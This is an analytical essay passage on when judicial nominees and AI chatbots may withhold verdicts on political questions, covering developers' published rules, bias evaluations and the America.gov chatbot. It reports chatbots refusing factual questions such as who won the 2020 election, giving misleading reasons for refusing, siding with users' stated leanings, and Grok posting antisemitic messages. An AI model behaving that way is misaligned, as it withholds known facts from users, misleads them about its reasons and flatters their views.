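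Eight days later, seven nominees gave similar replies (McNeil, *Seven judicial nominees refuse to say that Joe Biden won the 2020 election*, 2026). Philip Aubart said he wasn't "entirely sure" of the popular vote, which Biden won by about seven million. Joseph Falvey said the question "implicates a matter of public and political controversy". Cody Hiland said Biden had received the electoral vote, but he declined to discuss the popular vote, citing "a potential ethical violation". Hiland had resigned as a US attorney after the election, saying a new president would want his own people.

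"Certified" is true, but it can mislead. If a friend asks who won a football match and you reply that the referee recorded a win for Leeds, he will wonder whether you think the referee got it wrong. People normally say "won" when they believe it, so a nominee who says only "certified" suggests that the official result and the real one may differ. Kyle Reardon's earlier written reply was better because he said that Biden had received a majority of electoral votes, which Butler wouldn't say.

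Lawsuits about the 2020 election could still reach a nominee's court, so she would have good reason not to say how she would rule on them. In 2010, Kagan similarly declined to give senators her view of *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the recount in the 2000 election, because the question of when courts should step into disputed elections might come up again. But she could have said who became president without addressing that question.

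Saying who won the 2020 election would not prejudge a case in any way that matters. Federal courts can accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it, a practice called *judicial notice*. Barrett mentioned judicial notice when she agreed that COVID-19 was infectious. A judge who treats the election result as uncertain would be less fair to the parties, because she would be giving weight to a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

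Trump, who nominated these judges, still denies that he lost. Blumenthal told them that he was testing their independence and that somebody had prepared them to refuse. Coaching isn't dishonest in itself, and we can't be certain why each of them chose the word "certified". But fear of offending the president would explain the replies much better than judicial ethics does. If that is the reason, the nominees have given in to political pressure and are hiding it behind a rule designed to protect judges from such pressure.

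Some of their other refusals are easier to defend. None of the eleven would call the events of 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol, an "attack", though several acknowledged violence. One said the label could have legal consequences. That is a fair reason to avoid "insurrection", which has a legal meaning, but a weaker reason to avoid "attack", which is an ordinary word for a crowd assaulting police officers and forcing its way into a building.

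### Did nominees mislead senators about *Roe*?

A nominee can follow the Ginsburg rule and still be accused of deceit. At their hearings, Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh both described *Roe* as a Supreme Court precedent, and Kavanaugh called it settled. In June 2022 both voted to overturn it. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had supported both men, said their votes were inconsistent with what they had told her. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat who had also voted for them, said he had trusted their testimony.

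Collins's case rests partly on a private meeting. According to notes that the *New York Times* described, Kavanaugh stressed his respect for precedent and told her he was "a don't-rock-the-boat kind of judge". She understandably took this as reassurance.

Defenders of the justices reply that neither man promised to keep *Roe*, and that promising to keep it would have broken the same ethics rule as promising to overturn it. Every decision is a precedent until the Court overturns it, and *Brown* is famous partly because it overturned an earlier precedent. In 2010, Kagan had likewise called a gun rights decision "settled law" without saying that she agreed with it. Senators also had a warning about Kavanaugh, because during his hearing newspapers published a 2003 email in which he pointed out that the Court could always overrule its precedents and that three justices at the time would overrule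 *Roe*.

The email only partly helps Kavanaugh's defence. It shows that senators could have known what "settled" left open, but also that he knew. To a lawyer, the word can mean merely that lower courts must follow a decision for now, while many other listeners will think the question is closed. If Kavanaugh expected Collins to hear it that way, he misled her without lying, but he may not have meant to mislead anyone if he thought an experienced senator would understand the legal meaning.

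He could have removed the doubt by adding "but I'm not telling you whether I would vote to keep it". Barrett came closer to this in 2020, when she declined to include *Roe* among the few precedents that nobody seriously wants to overturn. Her reply was less reassuring but more honest about what she was leaving open.

### What carries over to AI systems

Like judges, AI systems serve people on all sides of political disputes, so a developer may want to borrow judges' reasons for restraint. Some of those reasons apply to AI systems much better than others.

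| Why the judge holds back | Does it apply to a chatbot? |
|---|---|
| She may have to decide a case on the question | No, unless somebody uses the chatbot to help decide cases |
| She hasn't yet heard the facts and arguments | Partly, though the chatbot can ask for them |
| Senators could demand promises in return for the job | Not directly, though a government could put pressure on the developer |
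| People on both sides need to trust her | Yes |

Ginsburg's main reason therefore doesn't apply to chatbots. If a chatbot tells a user that abortion should be legal, no one loses a fair hearing as a result. It can also revise its answer when the user makes a good argument, without breaking a promise. A developer that says its model "must remain impartial, like a judge" needs to explain what the model would be prejudging.

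The need for trust applies to chatbots too, but less strongly, because a user can ignore a chatbot or open another one, while somebody who loses in court has to obey a judge they usually couldn't choose. The number of people a popular chatbot talks to is a better reason for restraint than any comparison with a courtroom.

A judge's silence is also temporary. If a case about abortion reaches her, she has to vote, and the Supreme Court normally publishes its reasons. A chatbot that declines to take a side on abortion may never take one, so its user needs the facts and arguments in the same reply. The information condition is therefore more important for a chatbot than for a nominee.

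Kagan's complaint also has a counterpart for AI models. Senators have to decide whether to give a nominee power for life without seeing her future votes, whereas people who evaluate an AI model before its release can ask it the same question hundreds of times and see which side it picks. A developer can publish those results and still train the model to keep its opinions out of ordinary conversations. The results would not tell users everything, since models can behave differently when giving advice than when forced to choose.

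The second rule that Ringhand and Collins found in Ginsburg's testimony is that a nominee who declines to discuss open questions should still affirm settled ones. This rule applies fully to chatbots. If anything, a chatbot that won't say who won the 2020 presidential election has a weaker excuse than the nominees, because it will never have to rule on a lawsuit about the election.

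## What AI developers tell their models to do

AI developers write their own rules for what a model should do when a user asks about abortion or a disputed election, and can change them at any time, whereas judges follow codes of ethics that other people wrote. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Anthropic has described how it wants its Claude models to handle political subjects, and has published some of the traits it trains them to have. The two companies want similar behaviour in most situations.

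| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks a factual question | Answer from the evidence | Be accurate and comprehensive |
| The user asks a disputed moral or political question | Describe the main views without taking a side | Represent several perspectives, and give no opinion on subjects such as abortion |
| The question concerns a grave violation of rights, such as slavery | Say that it is wrong | No specific rule, but the model need not balance views where there is a moral consensus |
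| The user wants a one-sided essay | Usually write it | Make the best case for most viewpoints |

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to be objective by default, and treats questions of fact, preference and morality separately. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on the evidence and say no. If a user asks which of two novels is better, the model can compare them without implying that there is a correct answer, because the question is a matter of taste. On moral questions, the model should usually describe the relevant laws, customs and points of view without taking a side.

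OpenAI makes an exception for grave violations of basic rights. It wants its models to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A pupil who asks ChatGPT whether slavery was wrong should therefore get a yes, not just a list of what people thought at the time.

OpenAI also warns its models against false neutrality, which means treating a question as two-sided when there is no valid opposing view. Its example is about tall people and sport. Height plainly helps in basketball, so a model that replied "some people think so, but others disagree" would be inventing a dispute. A non-political example is useful because a model that has learned to be careful with generalisations about groups of people may hedge even when a generalisation is true and harmless.

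Another OpenAI rule forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda. OpenAI counts refusing to discuss controversial topics and leaving out viewpoints as steering, along with manipulating people and concealing relevant facts, so a refusal is not automatically neutral under these rules. OpenAI is also concerned that a model that avoids a topic in millions of conversations could exclude some views from public life. A model can still decline to give a verdict on abortion without breaking this rule, as long as it includes the serious arguments on each side.

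OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists objectivity as a "user-level" rule, which means a user can tell ChatGPT to drop it. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only an explicit instruction can do this, though a model may adjust its tone to suit the context. The model should comply if a user writes "argue like a committed socialist", but if she only complains about landlords, it shouldn't guess that she wants different facts. This rule is sensible because a user who gave the instruction knows why the answer is one-sided.

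### What OpenAI changed later

OpenAI kept its main rules on objectivity when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a simplified list of that version's rules, under which models should still assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and treat no topic as off limits. OpenAI also made some improvements in response to public feedback, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

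The same revision changed how models should refuse. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, quotes an earlier instruction that a refusal should usually be one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement such as "I can't help with that". OpenAI didn't want models to preach or comment on themselves. A model following this instruction would decline openly but withhold its reason, and "can't" would leave the user unsure whether it was unable or unwilling to help.

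Overall, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better than OpenAI's own models did, but they did badly on this one. Many of their refusals were long and included remarks that could seem judgmental. Still, a user who learns the real reason for a refusal can judge whether it is a good one. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its old refusal style with what it calls *safe completion*, which it expected to make replies more helpful and transparent about safety limits.

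The revisions of October and December 2025 mainly concerned mental health, emotional reliance on AI and teenage users. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for withheld verdicts because a question can already assume a verdict. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the courts cover up the fraud in 2020?" A model that lists possible motives doesn't state that there was fraud, but it seems to confirm the user's false belief. OpenAI announced the change in one sentence, which doesn't specify how a model should now answer such a question.

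### Anthropic's ideals and traits

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. In its 2025 post on political bias, it says Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should also be able to pass an *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

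Anthropic says Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but doesn't say whose consensus it means. This matters for climate change, where scientists agree but the public doesn't. A moral consensus can also be wrong. Most Americans accepted the imprisonment of Japanese Americans in 1942, and a model that balanced views only on disputed questions might have left out the case against it.

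Anthropic puts these ideals into Claude's system prompt. It also uses *character training*, in which it rewards a model for replies that come closer to a set of written traits. The post gives seven examples from training that Anthropic has done since early 2024, and they draw the line around disputed questions in different ways:

- *By the state of the argument.* Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.
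- *By subject.* Claude should not express personal opinions or take sides on topics such as abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration policy and social justice.
- *By how Claude comes across.* Nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers.

The first trait is close to the epistemic test. The second is stricter than Anthropic's general ideal, which covers only unsolicited opinions. A user who asks Claude whether abortion should be legal has asked for an opinion, but under this trait she should get information and several perspectives instead. Claude can openly give the reason stated in the trait, that it isn't Claude's place to influence people's views on such sensitive topics.

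Sorting questions by subject is simple, but most political subjects include factual questions. Immigration policy is on the list, for example, but whether immigrants commit more crime than other people is an empirical question. The trait restricts opinions, not facts, so a model that has learned it well should answer that question, while one that has learned only to avoid the subject of immigration might not.

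The third trait is the most likely to conflict with accuracy. Many listeners take "people are warming the planet" as a sign that the speaker is liberal, so a model that tried hard to hide its politics would have a reason to be vague about the science. Another trait is for Claude to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change his mind. But if he believes that vaccines cause autism, the data are a good reason to change it. Anthropic separately asks for factual accuracy on every topic, which should take priority in these cases. It describes the traits as experimental and subject to regular revision.

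### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published shorter instructions. Google says in its overview of the Gemini app that the model should reflect a wide range of viewpoints on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. That fits Gemini's answers in the *Washington Post*'s test, which nearly always included both sides.

In 2024 Google also restricted what Gemini would say about elections. When users asked about candidates, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer the question and suggested Google Search. Google had announced the restriction, and the risk of errors during an election is a fair reason for caution. But the reply implied that Gemini was unable to answer, when Google had chosen to restrict its answers.

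In its suggested system prompt for Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta tells the model not to refuse political prompts. Anthropic used that system prompt when it ran Llama 4 Maverick in its paired test, but the model still refused more often than any other model tested.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025. That July, one version told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. Requiring good evidence was reasonable, but it didn't prevent the posts.

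### The US government's neutrality requirements

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

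The two conditions treat facts and values differently, as the developers' own rules do. The exception for judgments that users can easily discover also encourages openness. Taken literally, the truth-seeking requirement would rule out a government chatbot that won't say who won the 2020 election.

But the order's examples are one-sided. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and names no conservative counterpart. An official who relies on those examples will look harder for progressive bias than for conservative bias.

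How companies could comply was still unclear in October 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). That December the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal purchasing, told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents about each model and a way for users to report bad answers. These requirements help agencies find out what a developer intended, but they don't settle which answers are neutral.

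### Commercial and political pressure

A company that sells to people of every party, and to the government, has an obvious interest in not offending them. OpenAI admits part of this in the December 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals. The question is whether the companies sincerely hold their other reasons for restraint, or give them because they sound more respectable than this one.

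OpenAI published its bias study less than three months after Trump signed the order. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* says the timing "may not be coincidental" and points out that the federal government is the technology industry's biggest buyer. The order may well have affected when companies published such studies and how they presented them. But it can't explain the rules themselves, because OpenAI's objectivity rules came out five months before it, and Anthropic had been training its traits into its models since early 2024. OpenAI had also said in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), about a week before the order, that it was developing new tests of political bias. Complaints about "woke" AI are older than all of these rules, though, so political pressure could still have influenced them.

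OpenAI's explanation is that people should be able to explore ideas "without being steered toward a particular worldview". The company adds that too much caution can limit exploration and too much opinion can feel like overreach. This is a good reason for restraint on open questions, and a commercial motive, such as keeping customers, doesn't make it false.

Commercial pressure becomes a problem when a company would lose customers by telling the truth. If millions of users believe that the 2020 election was stolen, a developer can please more users by having its model call the result disputed. The best evidence that a developer isn't doing this is a model that states unwelcome facts plainly to everyone, including the officials who buy it.

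The rules also leave room for pressure from businesses and governments. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It encourages businesses that build products on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, and users of those products may never see the businesses' instructions. Anthropic likewise lets businesses configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI also makes an exception to comply with local law when it adapts ChatGPT to different countries, though it promises to tell users about significant changes. Someone who has read the published rules therefore knows what to expect from ChatGPT or Claude, but not from a chatbot that a bank or a ministry has built with the same model.

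### Who decides which views are valid?

To apply OpenAI's exceptions, the model has to judge during the conversation, guided by its training, whether a question has no valid opposing view or an act is a grave violation of rights. Basketball and slavery are easy cases. Abortion is harder because each side accuses the other of violating a basic right, so the model can't tell from the exception alone whether to apply it.

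A commentary published by the NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects to the assumption that an answer is unbiased if it gives both sides. Its author doesn't need "both sides of flat earth theory or holocaust denial". OpenAI would agree, since it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But this wording doesn't settle the dispute, because people who disagree about whether a view deserves a hearing will also disagree about whether it is legitimate.

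In one scenario from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the researchers judged that two contrasting replies both broke OpenAI's rules on objectivity, though each made reasonable arguments. They concluded that what counts as objective is subjective and depends on context. In another scenario, about vaccines, OpenAI's models often refused, apparently to avoid spreading inaccurate claims. The researchers counted these refusals as breaches because OpenAI also wants its models to present a range of perspectives.

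OpenAI says that a more intelligent model would still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide everything and people would have nothing specific to object to. This is a strong argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has chosen the right ones.

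For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of a series of prompts. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

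People may therefore like objectivity in general but disagree with OpenAI about what it requires in the hardest cases. The comparison is indirect, because participants never read the rules and the ranking model applied its own interpretation of them. OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. It noted that people who judge one reply at a time may not consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI was right not to treat the survey as a vote, because approval can't show whether a conspiracy theory is true.

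### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the document. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules.

| Model | Replies that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
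| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the Model Spec, so it provides little evidence about political questions in particular. Most of the prompts are also simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. According to OpenAI, the gaps can arise because training lags behind a new rule or accidentally teaches the wrong lesson, or because a model behaves well on its training examples but differently in a new situation.

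OpenAI tested political replies more directly in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking then scored replies from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
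- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

In an example from The Decoder, a user asked why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. A reply that openly agreed scored 0.67, and a balanced reply that gave several perspectives scored 0.

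The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Replies to neutral or slightly slanted questions were close to objective. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most. When the models were biased, they most often gave personal opinions, covered only one side or echoed the user's emotional language. They rarely refused without a good reason.

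OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones.

A longer copy of the article that Briefly excerpted also criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. That is a little unfair, because the five faults it tests for serve as a working definition. But factual error is not one of them, so a reply that politely repeated a popular falsehood might score well. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, says the problem is "far from resolved" and complains that OpenAI has signed many more content deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones. Such deals don't prove that the answers lean left, but OpenAI's test can't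 rule out a slanted choice of sources, because it excluded replies that use web search.

Outside tests also found gaps between rules and behaviour. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control more than twice as often as on abortion, though Anthropic's trait names both subjects. In Pradhan and colleagues' study of advice, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave no verdict on policy questions, which is roughly what Anthropic asks for. GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always gave one, mostly for the side the user leaned towards. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who mentions a leaning hasn't explicitly told the model to abandon objectivity, so it should have taken sides much less often.

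## Applying the tests together

Someone who asks whether her state should raise the minimum wage is asking several questions at once, and one reply has to deal with them all. The procedure below is a proposed order for doing so.

1. *Split the question* into its factual and evaluative parts.
2. *Answer every factual part that has a well-supported answer.*
3. *Decide whether the rest is open.* If the evidence or arguments clearly favour one answer, give it.
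4. *When withholding a verdict, say so and give the true reason.*
5. *Supply the information* the listener needs to reach her own verdict.
6. *Describe the debate accurately*, including who disagrees, about what and in what proportion.
7. *Reverse the politics of the request.* If the reply would change, check that the evidence justifies the difference.

The splitting test comes first because people who decline to take a side on a policy question often decline to state the facts too. The reversing test comes last because it needs a finished reply. A speaker who doesn't know a fact, or who would do harm by revealing it, can leave it out as long as she doesn't pretend that nobody knows it.

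A reply can fail a step without being evasive. A librarian who says only "I don't recommend political books, because I serve everyone" gives the reader no information, but her reply is honest because she isn't hiding that she is declining, her reason, or an answer she knows.

### The America.gov chatbot

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. The General Services Administration runs the site, and the site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). When asked who won the 2020 election, the chatbot at first named Biden and cited the National Archives, which records the official electoral count (Katz, 2026, *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*).

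The refusals began that same day, before Trump had finished speaking at the launch. Weissert reported that the chatbot now replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Its handling of a question about grocery prices changed twice in one day. In the morning it answered that prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claim. It refused the question in the afternoon, but was answering similar ones again by evening, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*.

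In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot the next morning who won the 2020 election. It replied that it only answered questions about "U.S. government services and official information" and did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave her similar replies about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral count.

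The chatbot was also inconsistent about inflation. When asked on 30 September whether the country had suffered its worst inflation ever under Biden, it said no and cited official price data, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same day, it refused a similar question from CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale, according to *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026). By late afternoon it was giving Lotz answers to all three questions it had refused that morning.

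The table applies the procedure to the refusal that Lotz received when she asked who won.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the question | Who won is a factual question with no evaluative part |
| Answer the well-supported facts | Fails: the chatbot had given the answer, with a source, the day before |
| Decide whether the rest is open | Nothing is left to decide |
| Decline openly and give the true reason | Declines openly, but for a reason that doesn't fit the question |
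| Supply the information | Fails: the reply Lotz quotes contains neither the result nor a place to find it |
| Describe the debate accurately | Fails: "political commentary" implies that the result is a matter of opinion |
| Reverse the politics | Unclear |

The stated reason contradicts itself. If the chatbot answers questions about official information, it should be able to give an electoral count that the National Archives publishes. A user who believed the reply would also wrongly conclude that saying who won an election means taking a political position.

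The best mirrored request would have been to ask who won in 2016 while the chatbot was refusing to discuss 2020. None of these journalists describes doing that. On launch day the chatbot said that Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so it wasn't following a general rule against giving election results then.

The published replies don't show whether the chatbot was protecting Trump. Every question that journalists reported it refusing had an answer he would dislike, but the journalists were mostly checking claims he had made, so a filter that blocked all political questions would have produced the same pattern. The chatbot also gave at least one reporter the correction about inflation, which was unwelcome to him too, after the refusals had begun.

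### What could have caused the refusals?

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. One is chance, since a question near a model's limit for "too political" may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Another is that Gemini and Grok may have different limits. The third is *caching*, storing a reply and showing it to later users, which America.gov says it may do for up to two hours.

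These explanations account well for the differences between users on the same morning, which would be odd if somebody had switched off political answers for everyone. They account less well for the timing. Lotz got three refusals in the morning and three answers in the afternoon. If the three refusals had been randomly distributed among the six replies, there would have been a 1 in 20 chance of all three coming in the morning. The replies may not be independent, though, since a model that has just refused one question may be more likely to refuse the next. Caching can prolong a refusal or spread it to more people, but it can't produce the first one. A two-hour cache also can't explain why refusals from Tuesday afternoon returned on Wednesday morning.

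The first refusals also came within hours of the launch, while reporters were publishing answers that contradicted the president. A deliberate change is therefore fairly likely, but we can't tell from this who made it or why. An official may have wanted to spare Trump embarrassment, or an engineer may have seen too many political questions on a site about passports and Medicare and told the chatbot to avoid politics. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation could be chance, or that the chatbot's guardrails could be aligning its replies with what the president or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about those guardrails.

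The White House told several news organisations that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". Raw Story quotes an unsigned email that says much the same and also promises more features. Neither version confirms or denies that anybody had changed the chatbot's instructions, so as a reply to the question of why the answers had changed, this is a disguised non-answer. It also makes the refusals harder to defend, because withholding a federal record doesn't give anyone more accurate federal information.

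The refusal was evasive whichever explanation is right, because it withheld an answer that the service had and gave a reason that didn't apply. This is true even if nobody intended it. Suppose a new employee at a government call centre reads callers a script that describes election results as political commentary. She may believe the script and want to help, but her callers still don't get the known results, and they are misled about why.

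Intent matters more for deciding who is to blame. If the refusals were accidental, the agency was careless to launch a national service without checking how it handled one of the most predictable questions. If somebody ordered the refusals to protect Trump and disguised them as neutrality, that person deceived the public. The government could help people tell these cases apart by publishing the chatbot's instructions and the date of each change, much as xAI has published Grok's system prompts.

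### Can a service limit what it answers?

The best defence of the refusal is that America.gov exists to help people use government services. Nobody expects a Medicare helpline to say who won an election. An operator who replies "we only deal with Medicare" gives a true reason that applies to every caller, and nobody will conclude that the election result is in doubt. The duty to answer factual questions that have well-supported answers therefore needs a limit, and a speaker's job is a reasonable one. America.gov has a particular reason to be careful, because the government plans to let people apply for services such as Medicare through it in 2027, and people of every party will need to trust it.

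But a limit on scope is a good defence only if the service keeps to it. America.gov's opening message invites people to start there for "whatever you need from government". On launch day, the chatbot discussed presidents' salaries and the name of the department that occupies the Pentagon. According to Stan, it also recites a rewritten poem from the video game Minecraft to anyone who types "play Minecraft". Most importantly, it gave some users the 2020 result on the same day it told others the subject was off limits.

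The government could set a real limit by announcing it in advance, defining it by subject and applying it to everybody. The chatbot could then say, "I only help people use government services, so I don't answer questions about elections. The National Archives publishes the official results." This reply is acceptable because the chatbot doesn't call a fact an opinion, and it tells the user where to look. Even so, "Joe Biden won, by 306 electoral votes to 232" is shorter and more useful.

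### Abortion

Abortion is a better subject for restraint. If a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, there are facts to report about the law and about pregnancy, but people who agreed on all of them could still reasonably disagree about the verdict. An acceptable reply might be:

> "I don't take sides on abortion, because people with very different moral views use me and I don't want to push them either way. Most of the argument is about whether a fetus has the same right to live as a baby and, if it does, whether the law can make a woman carry it. Opponents of legal abortion say that every human life deserves protection from conception. Supporters say that an early fetus can't yet think or feel, and that nobody should have to let another being use her body. Many people would allow abortion early in pregnancy but not late. In the United States, the law depends on the state.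 If you tell me where you live, I can look up the rules there."

An evasive reply might be:

> "Abortion raises hard questions about life, health and freedom. It is very safe when a trained professional performs it, and each state now sets its own rules. What matters most is that people have accurate information."

The evasive reply sounds responsive and contains no false statement of fact, but the chatbot never says that it is declining to answer. It offers evidence only about safety, which supporters of legal abortion are more likely to cite, and presents neither side's main argument. The reply's last sentence sounds like a conclusion but has nothing to do with whether abortion should be legal.

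The chatbot should give much the same reply to a user who says she is a Catholic and to one who says she is a feminist, though it might explain more of the argument that each knows less well. If a user asks whether abortion should be illegal "because it causes breast cancer", the chatbot should first say that large studies have found no such link. It can then decline to give a verdict on the law.

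### The origin of COVID-19

Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is a factual question, but the evidence doesn't settle it. A speaker can still give a verdict by saying how likely each answer is. An acceptable reply might be:

> "Probably not, but nobody knows for certain. Experts surveyed in 2024 gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average, and a research accident 21%. China hasn't shared some early genetic sequences or enough information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories, so nobody can rule out an accident."

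An evasive reply might be:

> "Experts disagree about where the virus came from, and we may never know."

A speaker who has read the survey knows that the experts lean clearly towards a natural origin, but her listener is likely to imagine an even split.

It is easy to write mirrored requests for this question. A chatbot should answer "probably" to a user who asks whether the virus came from animals, then give the same figures and gaps in the evidence that it would give a user who asks the mirrored question. If it emphasises the missing Chinese data to one user and the experts' 77% figure to the other, it helps each of them believe what they may already suspect.

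This question also shows that an official answer can differ from a well-supported one. A chatbot that relies on government websites could answer "yes", link to the Trump administration's "Lab Leak" page and still overstate the evidence. On the 2020 election, the official record and the evidence agree. Where they don't, a government chatbot should say whose conclusion it is reporting, as America.gov did when it attributed its answer on climate change to "federal climate-science pages". It should also indicate that other experts disagree.

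### Where the steps conflict

Giving the true reason for declining can do harm or reveal what the speaker is protecting. Suppose a reporter asks a civil servant whether her minister's employment figures are correct. She knows they are wrong but would lose her job for saying so. If she replies "I'd be fired for answering that", she has effectively told the reporter that they are wrong. "I'm not allowed to discuss the figures" is less complete but still true, if her department has such a rule. A speaker who can't give her full reason should give a vaguer true one or say that she can't explain, even if this makes her listener suspicious.

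Describing the debate accurately can conflict with leaving the listener free to decide. The abortion reply above omits the fact that most philosophers surveyed in 2020 thought early abortion permissible. Including this fact might persuade some users to defer to philosophers on a question they could think through themselves, but omitting it withholds relevant information. A reasonable compromise is to leave it out of a first reply about the law, since moral permissibility is a slightly different question, and to give it readily to anyone who asks what philosophers think.

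A full and fair account may also reveal the speaker's own opinion. If the evidence on a proposed carbon tax strongly favours one side, her summary will favour that side too, and listeners may guess how she would vote. She should accept this, because weakening the summary to hide her opinion would leave them worse informed, which is worse than letting some of them guess her politics.

A voice assistant that has time for only one sentence can say that Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but it can't set out the case for and against legal abortion. "I don't take sides on that, but I can go through the main arguments" is enough for a first reply if the assistant does go through them when asked.

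People using the procedure must still judge which questions are open. Two thoughtful teachers may disagree about whether the argument over same-sex marriage is finished, so one gives her class a verdict and the other presents both sides. Neither is being evasive if each can explain how she decided and would apply the same standard when it favoured her opponents. Honest people can therefore reply differently, particularly on moral questions. They have much less room to differ on the result of the 2020 election, because the evidence is conclusive and no question of value remains.
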